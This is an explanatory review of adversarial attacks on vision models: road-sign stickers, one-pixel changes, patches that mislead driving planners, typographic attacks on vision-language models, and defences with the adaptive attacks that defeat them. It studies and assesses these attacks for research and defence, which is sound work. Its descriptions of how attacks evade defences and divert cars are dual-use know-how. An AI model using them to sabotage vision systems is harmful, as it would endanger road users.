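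Radar can't read signs, but it can detect a car or another solid obstacle ahead, so it may prevent a collision after the vehicle using it has missed a stop sign.

The driver is another safeguard. Beene noted in 2020 that the driver-assistance systems on sale still required an attentive driver, and McAfee's driver stopped the Tesla from reaching 85 mph. That safeguard is disappearing in some vehicles. Sun, Li and colleagues note in *Beyond Crash* (2026) that companies such as Waymo and Baidu now run large robotaxi services.

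### Attacks on end-to-end planners

The simulated car in the 2023 study had separate programs for detecting, tracking, planning and braking, and the tracking program kept many of the detector's errors from affecting the braking. An *end-to-end planner* is a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path, often without a separate list of detected signs, so there may be no later step that corrects an error.

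Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four research planners that choose from a fixed set of possible paths. Each planner scores every path and returns the highest-scoring one. If two paths have similar scores, a small change to the image can make the planner choose a dangerous one, much as a perturbation can push an image across a classifier's decision boundary. None of the four had a separate safety check on the chosen path.

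The researchers knew the planners' weights and computed one patch per planner to work in many scenes. They digitally pasted each patch onto nearby vehicles in recorded street scenes, covering half of each vehicle's outline. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
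| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random patch is a useful control that many sticker experiments lack. It shows that merely covering part of a vehicle made almost no difference for three of the planners. The paper also reports an "attack success rate", but random patches counted as successes in 42% to 55% of cases, so the collision rate is far more informative.

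Faint changes to the whole front-camera image raised the collision rates much more, to between 25.8% and 50.7%, but an attacker would need access to the car's video feed to make them. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend checking that the chosen path is safe before the car follows it.

The patches that Fernandez and colleagues tested on bus shelters and billboards made driving models recommend unsafe actions, though such a recommendation does not necessarily cause a collision. The researchers considered the patches most relevant at 10 to 25 metres, which covers the distances at which a car in town has to start braking.

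Sun and colleagues simulated an attack in which a screen on the car ahead showed changing patterns that gradually led the car behind it off its route, while it otherwise drove normally. The attack brought the car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models. It succeeded slightly less often on routes with more intersections. The physical tests used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen, so the attack remains unproven on full-sized cars.

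These experiments show that a patch can affect a planner without hiding or imitating any sign, so reading signs more reliably would not be enough to protect such a system. None of the experiments used a production car or a sticker on a road sign.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether the sticker attack is a realistic threat, because anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can pull it down or put a bag over it. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had introduced the fast gradient sign method four years earlier.

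They compare the attacks by effort and reliability. Computing a good sticker takes skill and effort, and it may not work on the car's model. Knocking the sign down works against every camera, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker could also cover the sign with a picture of another one. The later car tests support this comparison, since experts with help from the original developers failed in 28 of 30 combinations.

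Gilmer and colleagues add that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some intersections lack the sign they should have, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. People also wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A safe car needs to handle all of this, and the same precautions would help against a hidden sign. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs.

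Gilmer and colleagues accept, however, that an inconspicuous change may be easier to deny and may stay in place longer before anyone notices. Many drivers could report a fallen stop sign, since it endangers all of them, but a sticker that looks like graffiti might affect only one model of car, as the two successful attacks on C2 did, while everyone else stops as usual.

An attacker also can't create a false sign by removing a real one. They could put up a convincing fake, but people would see it too, whereas DiffSign posters fool detectors far more often than people. Spatial memorization makes such false signs easier to exploit, and preparing a car for missing signs doesn't help it ignore extra ones. Gilmer and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against the classic threat of a hidden stop sign, but much weaker against false signs and the diverted routes studied by Sun and colleagues.

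### Incidents and rules

Researchers ran all the tests on production cars, and their papers document no malicious use of a computed sticker or poster on a public road. In 2020, Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, told Beene that such an attack was "quite improbable" before truly autonomous vehicles arrived, and he hoped manufacturers would have fixed the flaws by then. Robotaxis have since arrived, so his first point is less reassuring now.

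The lack of documented cases doesn't prove that none has happened. An investigator might mistake a sticker for ordinary graffiti, and would need the car's recordings to find out how the car classified the sign. By contrast, Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocked-over stop signs already occur "in the wild".

The main international rule on car cybersecurity, UN Regulation No. 155, applies in the European Union and Japan, among other places. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer must have a system for identifying and assessing cyber risks, reducing them, testing the protections and monitoring for new attacks. The regulation doesn't set a pass mark for reading altered road signs.

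A manufacturer therefore has to judge how likely a sticker attack is and how much harm it could do. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggest two checks to help judge the likelihood: whether someone else can reproduce the attack from the published description or code, and whether a malicious person could carry it out in real conditions. They warn that measuring a model's resistance to attack and testing the security of AI software are still unsolved problems.

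The hiding attacks in the Irvine study were not very practical by these two tests. The group had no public code to work from, and only two combinations worked on a car. But a risk assessment based on this result could quickly become outdated, because one released program or one leaked model would make such attacks much easier to develop.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Beene that autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test" to show that they can safely detect and respond to real-world situations. At the time, safety advocates were urging US regulators and lawmakers to require this kind of evaluation.

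## What the attacks show about how vision models fail

Adversarial examples are often taken as proof that a network hasn't learned what a dog or a stop sign is. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing facade with nothing behind it. The argument has four steps:

1. People still give the right answer after the change.
2. The model gives a different answer.
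3. The model must therefore rely on something other than what people rely on.
4. High accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave on altered ones.

Experiments can check steps 1 and 2 directly. Step 3 is harder to establish, because it depends on why the attacks work.

### Perturbations that also affect people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, then asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had computed the perturbations using ten convolutional networks, to which they added a layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 out of 255. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down,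 which kept its strength but almost never misled a network.

People made more mistakes with the working perturbation than with the upside-down one. In the cat and dog test, this was true of 22 of 35 participants. In another test, participants chose between two labels that were both wrong. When shown an airplane perturbed towards "dog", for example, they chose "dog" more often than chance would predict, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image.

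The same pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a slight effect without a time limit. They showed people two versions of one picture, perturbed towards different wrong labels, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. With pixel values changed by at most two steps out of 255, people picked the version perturbed towards the label they were asked about in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the researchers hadn't used to compute the perturbations picked that version in 85.3%.

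People made few mistakes when they only had to label one perturbed picture. Step 1 is therefore right about the answers people give, but wrong if it means people are completely unaffected by the change. Both experiments perturbed the whole picture, so they are weak evidence about single pixels or stickers. Step 1 can also fail with stickers because they can make a sign look different to people too. The tape on McAfee's 35 mph sign, for example, made the 3 look a little like an 8 to anyone.

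### How often the model changes its answer

Step 2 holds for only some images. The search for a single-pixel change altered about 30% of correct answers on CIFAR-10, though a different search might change more. The wrong labels also had fairly low confidence scores, which Su and colleagues report averaged 54% to 60% on the original CIFAR-10 images. In their comparison on one network, changing one pixel succeeded on 35.20% of images with an average score of 60%, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel, succeeded on 93.67% with an average score of 93%.

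Image size and network size also limit how widely the conclusion applies. Morshed and colleagues argue that low-resolution images and shallow networks are more vulnerable because each pixel has more influence. In tests by Vargas and Su, the attack succeeded on 59% of images with LeNet, a small early network, and 33% with a much deeper ResNet. This fits the argument, but the networks differ in more than depth.

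### Many small changes or one large one

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity. A linear classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight and sums the results, so tiny changes to many values can add up to a large change in the total.

Suppose a linear classifier labels a 32 by 32 colour picture "cat" when its score is above zero. The classifier's 3,072 weights have an average size of 0.01. A plain grey picture, with every colour value at 0.5, scores 0.5. An attacker changes some of these values by a fixed step, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by the number of values changed times the step times the average weight size.

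| Change | Values changed | Step | Fall in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, slightly | 3,072 | 0.02 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| One pixel, as far as possible | 3 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| Sticker of 10 by 10 pixels | 300 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The faint change and the sticker both succeed. The single pixel would succeed only if its weights were more than 33 times the average, or if the score had started below 0.015. If the weights stayed the same size, the faint change would have 49 times the effect on a 224 by 224 picture, while the single pixel's effect would not change. Under the linear account, larger images should therefore be more vulnerable to faint changes across the whole image, but not to changes in a single pixel.

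Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, so a model doesn't need many layers to be vulnerable.

Su and colleagues reply that small changes adding up "might not be necessary" to explain the weakness, since changing one pixel was enough for many of their images. This is right for those images, but it doesn't refute the linear account, because one pixel can also mislead a linear model if that pixel is very influential or the image starts close to the decision boundary.

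Deep networks are not linear, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) measured how much this matters when one pixel changes. The paper stopped attacks partway through, used the gradient to predict how far changing one more pixel would reduce the correct label's lead, and then made the change to check the prediction. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from a public collection of robust models, the correlation between prediction and result was only 0.10 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. On ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04.

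However, the effects of separate pixels did add up. Swapping one altered pixel for another had an effect that closely matched the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. The results therefore fit Goodfellow and colleagues' idea of additive effects better than their idea of a linear response, because a pixel's effect isn't proportional to how far its colour moves. Most of the networks had been trained to resist attacks, so ordinary ones may behave differently.

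### One pixel's path through the layers

A single pixel can matter only if its influence reaches the last layer. To follow it, Vargas and Su run a network on the original picture and on the altered one, and subtract the two sets of values at every layer. For layer $i$, their *propagation map* keeps the largest difference at each position across all filters $k$:

$$PM_i=\max_k\big(FM_{i,k}-FM^{adv}_{i,k}\big)$$

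A feature map is the grid of values that one filter produces. In a successful attack on a ResNet, the difference between the feature maps of the original and altered images began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map.

But the effects of failed attacks often spread just as far. In one failed attack, the score for the correct label fell from 99% to 52%. In another, it fell only from 100% to 99%, although the change had spread widely. Average maps for 318 successes and 682 failures looked similar, except that the failures tended to lie further from the centre of the picture. The maps therefore show that one pixel can influence the whole network, but not why some pixels change the label. The formula may also hide a difference between successes and failures, because it doesn't take absolute values and so can miss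 places where the attack raised a filter's output.

Their test of moving a successful colour change to another pixel is more informative.

| Network | Original attack | Same change, neighbouring pixel | Same change, random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 33% | 31.3% | 3.1% |

The last two columns count only images on which the original attack had worked. Vargas and Su attribute the results to *receptive fields*, the patches of the picture that a filter processes at once, which neighbouring pixels mostly share. But each filter applies different weights to neighbouring pixels, and the shifted change failed two times in three, so the exact position still matters. The similar rates for two very different networks could also come from the pictures, in which neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

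Islam, Chacko and colleagues found a similar pattern of growth in a vision transformer (*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, 2025). They perturbed whole pictures, not single pixels, and compared the network's internal values for the original and perturbed pictures at each of its 12 layers. The values barely differed in the first three layers and diverged sharply in the last three. A large difference in the final layer is expected, because the attack was designed to change that layer's output.

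### Useful patterns that people don't see

The most direct evidence for step 3 comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a *feature* as any number that can be computed from an image. With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

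$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't steer a network away from non-robust ones.

To test whether pictures contain patterns that people don't notice but that help a network classify them correctly, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that a network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

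A network trained on images that had been perturbed to fool a classifier, and labelled with the wrong classes the perturbations were meant to produce, was then tested on ordinary images. It classified 63.3% of them correctly when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then have called ordinary dogs "cat", yet 43.7% of its answers were correct. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to predict the correct label in ordinary images.

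This would also explain transfer attacks, because networks trained on similar pictures should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often attacks computed on a ResNet-50 also fooled it.

But the patterns may be less foreign than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small details that people also use to recognize things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The model would then rely on some of the same evidence as people but give too much weight to a detail that is easy to disturb. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations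 from them alone.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people can see what the machine responds to. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the machine's label, even for pictures that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and the machine. That agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, which had let people guess from superficial features such as colour.

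Non-robust features are a poor explanation for the one-pixel attack. A faint change to the whole picture can add a pattern typical of cats, but one dot can hardly do so. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular trained network. There are signs of both non-robust features and bugs in the results of Su and colleagues. Cats and dogs were easy to confuse, as we would expect if they share features, but the pairs of labels for which the attack worked in only one direction differed between networks. A direct test would be to relabel one-pixel examples, as Ilyas and colleagues did with theirs, and see whether a new network can learn from them.

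A sticker has room for a pattern, so the account fits stickers better. But people may be able to see that pattern. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the patch that made networks output "toaster" looks somewhat like a toaster to people.

### Ordinary errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples can be explained without assuming any special weakness. A network that sometimes misclassifies pictures with random noise added must also misclassify some pictures very close to the clean originals.

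The reason is geometric. Suppose the decision boundary is flat, and random noise of strength $\sigma$ on every colour value causes errors at a rate $\mu$. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. A noisy CIFAR-10 picture typically lies 5.54 away from the clean one, because the noise affects 3,072 values at once. Almost all of that movement runs alongside the boundary, while an attacker heads straight for it and needs less than a twentieth of the distance.

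Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the nearest errors Ford and colleagues found were mostly about as far away as the formula predicts. One exception was a network trained against attacks on handwritten digits, which resisted small perturbations but didn't get better at handling noise. Training on noise doesn't always help against attacks either. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, FGSM still fooled the network 86% to 90% of the time. Training on adversarial examples cut a similar network's error rate to 17.9%.

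The formula uses straight-line distance, so it doesn't directly apply to one-pixel attacks. In the tests on Kaggle's pictures, the average one-pixel change was about 0.9 long, well beyond 0.23, but the attacker couldn't freely choose its direction. If the boundary is flat and the pixel is typical, such a change would move the picture only about an eighth of the way to the boundary. One pixel is enough only if it has an unusually large effect on the classifier's output or the picture is unusually close to being misclassified. The higher success rate on Kaggle's noisier pictures fits the second possibility.

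A sticker moves the picture much further. The 10 by 10 sticker in the example above moves it by 8.7, more than the typical noise does, so unsurprisingly some sticker of that size works. Tests on driving planners showed that random patches usually do little, so the direction of the change still matters more than the distance.

This account weakens step 3, because people also make mistakes on noisy images and so should have adversarial examples of their own. Veerabadran and colleagues note that these may differ from the ones that fool a network.

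Ford and colleagues tested one ImageNet network on very noisy pictures, and it classified 57% correctly. On compressed copies of such pictures, its accuracy was 10%, although people could hardly tell the compressed and uncompressed versions apart and nobody had altered either to fool the network. A network can be accurate on clean pictures and still have weaknesses of this kind. Accuracy on noisy and otherwise degraded pictures is a better guide to them, and is much easier to measure than resistance to attack.

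### Robust models and human categories

If classifiers were brittle only because they rely on the wrong features, a model that resists attacks should classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist faint changes across the whole image. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

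Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. Each picture was designed around two of the four classifiers, and exactly one of them had to match a person's choice, so the classifiers' average was bound to be 50%. Their similar scores do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

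*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise found that networks trained to resist attacks diverge from activity in macaque visual cortex. A model can therefore keep its answer under attack and still sort pictures differently from people, so step 3 can be true of models for which step 2 is mostly false.

### Larger models, transformers and vision-language models

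Larger models do better against faint changes to the whole image. Among the four classifiers, a ResNet with 45 million weights was right on 42.2% of attacked pictures, while two models with almost 200 million weights were right on 60.1% and 62.3%. One of these larger models was convolutional and the other a transformer, so size and training seem to matter more than the basic design. The ResNet also had a shorter training schedule, so size may not explain the whole difference.

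*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tested three designs with direct attacks that could alter up to 20 pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture. The table gives the share of pictures that each network still labelled correctly. All three training methods use adversarial examples.

| Training method | ResNet-18 type | ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | Swin-T (transformer) |
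|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sAT | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| One-step sTRADES | 31.0% | 71.0% | 43.2% |
| Fast-LS, the paper's method | 63.0% | 78.6% | 58.9% |

The training method mattered far more than the model's design. The transformer came last under the best method, but transformers tend to do badly on small datasets like CIFAR-10 unless they have first trained on a larger one.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports direct attacks on XCiT, a transformer trained for robustness, using ImageNet pictures. When the black-box attack Sparse-RS could change 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, 40.3% of pictures survived. In earlier tests, only 4.2% survived the same attack on an ordinary ResNet. A white-box attack cut XCiT's figure to 30.5%. XCiT did much better than the ResNet, but its robust training may fully explain the difference.

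Transfer attacks can make a new design look safer than it is. When researchers computed perturbations on one detector and tried them on a second with a transformer backbone, the second detector lost less than half of its score. This shows only that the two models have different weaknesses, and an attack computed on the second detector itself might do far more damage.

Vision-language models are also vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which misleading words in an image cause errors. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which such words lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average, and adds that the weakness persists across model sizes. Many vision-language models process images with CLIP, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the problem to particular circuits inside it. Adjusting those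 circuits without retraining made the models considerably more accurate on images with misleading text.

Researchers have also developed sparse and patch attacks for vision-language models. *XSPA* (2026) is a transfer attack that changes an X-shaped set of pixels. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) attacks a model directly with a patch, using only the model's final answers. Testing whether these models are less brittle than older classifiers would require running the same direct attack on both, with the same pictures and number of altered pixels.

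## Defences against stickers and patches that carry no guarantee

A median filter can restore a single altered pixel from its neighbours, but inside a sticker most of the neighbours are altered too. Researchers have therefore developed defences for patches. None of those in this section is proven to work, so the evidence for each depends on how strong the attacks tested against it were.

### Cleaning the image

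Many adversarial patches look like coloured static, with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, use this to find and suppress them. (The "gradient" in the title is the change in colour from one pixel to the next, not the gradient of the loss.) Their program measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel and rescales the result to a number $g$ between 0 and 1. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets $g$ to zero in every block where the average is too low to suggest a patch. Finally, it multiplies each pixel value $x$ by a factor that depends on $g$:

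$$\hat{x}=x\,(1-\lambda g)$$

With $\lambda=2.3$, a pixel value of 0.8 where $g$ is 0.3 falls to about 0.25. Where $g$ is above 0.43, the pixel turns black.

Hayes's *digital watermarking*, another defence from 2018, uses the gradient of the loss to look for dense groups of pixels with an unusually strong influence on the label, and masks them. In a clean picture, however, the most influential pixels usually belong to the object itself.

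Naseer and colleagues compared several defences on ImageNet, using patches that covered about 2% of each picture. The first two columns of figures give the network's accuracy, and the last gives the success rate of a second attack adapted to the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, pictures with a patch | Success of the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 88% |
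| Local gradients smoothing | 71.05% | 70.90% | 18% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.77% | 67.70% | 25.6% |
| Median filter | 70.59% | 63.90% | 75% |
| JPEG compression | 70.04% | 45.00% | 73.3% |

Watermarking did worse on clean pictures than on attacked ones, probably because a patch near the edge drew the mask away from the object. The median filter and JPEG compression seemed to help until attackers took them into account. Only the two defences designed for patches seemed to keep working against attackers who did so.

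Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) broke both defences in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They used patches of the same size and placed them only in the corners of the picture. When they designed the patches without accounting for the defence, the network classified 78% of pictures correctly with gradient smoothing and 56% with watermarking. When they accounted for the defence, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. With patches covering about 4% of the picture, it fell to 3% and 5%.

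The two teams got such different results for gradient smoothing partly because they handled its thresholds differently. A rule such as "darken this block if its average is above 0.1" gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a slight change to one pixel almost never moves the block across the threshold. Naseer and colleagues used a standard workaround: they ran the picture through the defence but computed the gradient as if the defence had left the picture unchanged. This approximation works well for JPEG compression, which changes a picture only slightly, but poorly for a defence that turns a patch black. Chiang and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the darkening step, which gave the attack enough information even though the thresholds still gave none. The attacks also differed in difficulty, because Chiang and colleagues accepted any wrong label while Naseer and colleagues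 required a chosen one.

### Why the attack has to know the defence

Testing a defence against an attack gives only an upper limit on how well the defence works. A network that classifies 78% of attacked pictures correctly might manage only 14% against a better attack. Testing with an attack that ignores the defence is especially uninformative, because the developers usually designed the defence with that attack in mind.

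An adaptive attack therefore keeps the defence in place during the search. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation or uses a search that needs only scores. If the defence is random, the attacker averages over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues did with random views of an object. A failed attack is evidence of robustness, but it may also mean that the attacker chose a bad approximation, as in the case of gradient smoothing.

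A defence that stops only attackers who don't know about it still has some use. It would block a patch copied from an old paper, and an attacker may not know which defence a particular car uses. But a manufacturer installs the same software in many cars and leaves it there for years, which gives an attacker plenty of time to find out.

Cleaning can also harm pictures that nobody has attacked. *Jujutsu* (2021) points out that natural features often exceed the thresholds of such defences, which then mistake many harmless pictures for attacks. Road signs may be difficult because white letters on a red background produce the kind of sharp edges that gradient smoothing suppresses.

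### Training on attacks

*Adversarial training* changes the network instead of the picture. Yan and Yin describe it as one of two promising directions of defence. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as high as possible for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so in practice the training program attacks each batch of pictures with a method such as projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, and repeats this many times.

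The result depends on $\Delta$, the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Most researchers let the attacker change every pixel by a small amount. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested whether training against such changes also protects a road-sign classifier against stickers. During training, they gradually raised the limit on the change to each colour value to 16 out of 255. Against changes of that size across the whole picture, the network trained this way classified 64% of signs correctly, compared with 10% for an ordinary network. Against stickers on stop signs, it classified only 42.5% correctly, compared with 25% for the ordinary network.

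The training had therefore worked, but against the wrong attack, because a network trained only on changes of up to 16 steps hasn't learned to handle a region that changes from red to black. Raising the limit further didn't solve the problem. With a limit of 32, accuracy on clean signs fell to about 66%.

Wu and colleagues let the attacker place one small rectangle anywhere in the picture and fill it with any pattern. To find the worst rectangle quickly, their program first slides a plain grey one across the picture and records where it raises the loss most. It then uses PGD to choose the colours for a rectangle there. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist ten positions and tries the grey rectangle only at those. For road signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the rectangle was 7 by 7 pixels, or about 5% of the picture.

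The researchers tested the networks on the 40 stop signs described earlier, with digital stickers in the same positions as in the 2017 experiment. The table also includes randomized smoothing for comparison. This method classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label.

| Training or defence | Clean signs of all types | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.69% | 25% |
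| Training on faint changes | 96.95% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.22% | 62.5% |
| Training on rectangles, full search | 92.51% | 90.5% |
| Training on rectangles, faster search | 95.82% | 84% |

This is stronger evidence than the early tests of image cleaning provided. The attacker had the trained network's weights and ran 1,000 steps against it, and the defence has no separate cleaning step that an attacker could overlook. The stickers were also several small rectangles, whereas the training attack used one square.

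The 90.5% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of four versions that differed only in the number of PGD steps used in training. The others scored between 79% and 88.5%. Shape also mattered, since training on rectangles of 10 by 5 pixels, which have almost the same area, gave at most 85%. The full search made the network misclassify about six more clean signs in every hundred, and a driver would meet clean signs far more often than signs with stickers.

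Larger patches weaken the protection. In a separate test on signs of all types, a network trained with the faster search classified 88% of pictures correctly when the patch covered a tenth of the picture, 72% when it covered a fifth and 59% when it covered a quarter. An ordinary network scored 59%, 33% and 22%. All these tests were digital, so they left out the step of photographing the sign with a camera, which usually makes an attack harder.

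Adversarial training is harder for detectors. *IPG* (2025) warns that a model trained on patches may resist only patches like those used in training. Objects and patches can appear anywhere in a street scene, so computing a new patch for every combination of positions during training is impractical.

### Finding the patch by testing it on other pictures

A patch that works in any scene has to overpower whatever else is in the picture. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turn this strength into a way of detecting it:

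1. The program computes a heat map of the regions that most influenced the network's label.
2. It cuts out the most influential region, leaving out parts that support other likely labels.
3. It pastes that region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many of them now get the same label.
4. It repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's content, to check whether the region misleads the network merely by covering things up.

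SentiNet measures how many other pictures change label when a suspect region is pasted onto them, and how much of their contents the region hides. A patch changes many labels while hiding little, whereas an ordinary object, such as a dog's head, rarely changes many labels unless it is large enough to hide the pictures' contents. SentiNet learns the normal range of both measurements from clean pictures and raises an alarm when a region falls outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

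It caught 333 of 338 successful digital attacks with the "toaster" patch by Brown and colleagues, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean pictures. In a video of a printed patch next to a banana, it caught 93.7% of frames, and in a video without the patch, it wrongly flagged 9.8%. A majority vote over every ten frames removed the errors in both videos.

Chou and colleagues also tried to beat their own system. In the most natural attack, they computed a patch to mislead the network without the heat map highlighting it. These two aims conflicted, because a region with little influence on the label can't change the label. At the best balance between them, patches achieved both in only about 10% of attempts.

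SentiNet is less suited to stop signs. RP2, the method behind the 2017 stickers, computes them for one kind of sign, so they may do nothing when pasted onto pictures of other things. Chou and colleagues say SentiNet may be weak against patches that work only on particular pictures and patches made of separate pieces. Their only test on stop signs used a different attack, in which someone had tampered with the training data so that a flower sticker triggered a wrong label. SentiNet caught 85% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 13.1% of clean signs. It also took about 2.5 seconds per picture, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 33 metres in that time.

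### Newer patch detectors

Later methods look for the patch directly, then usually mask it and run the detector on what remains. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions, with 94 patches that hide people from 11 detectors. The table gives the average precision for finding people with each defence, and the outcome when the attacker took the defence into account. Without any defence, the average precision was 30.7.

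| Defence | What it looks for | Average precision | Against an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Areas unlike those in clean pictures | 76.5 | Weaker than a similar, random method |
| PAD | Areas that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training data | 75.9 | Affected |
| Local gradients smoothing | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.6 | Beaten by smoother patches |
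| SAC | Patch outlines learned from examples | 60.9 | Easily beaten |
| Jedi | Areas with high entropy (irregular detail) | 58.9 | Relatively robust |

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, through which an attacker can't easily compute gradients. That is a weak reason for confidence, since gradient smoothing also seemed safe until someone attacked it with a better gradient. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture. In photographs of printed patches, it did worse than many of the other defences because it often mistook people for patches.

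Jedi's resistance has a better explanation. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch needs irregular detail to work, so an attacker who removes the detail also weakens the patch. The same trade-off protected SentiNet.

Natural-looking patches were the hardest to find. Most defences barely improved the score against two attacks that use image generators, and one defence lowered it. But these patches were much weaker, leaving the undefended detectors with scores above 70. An attacker may have to choose between a patch that works well and one that is hard to find.

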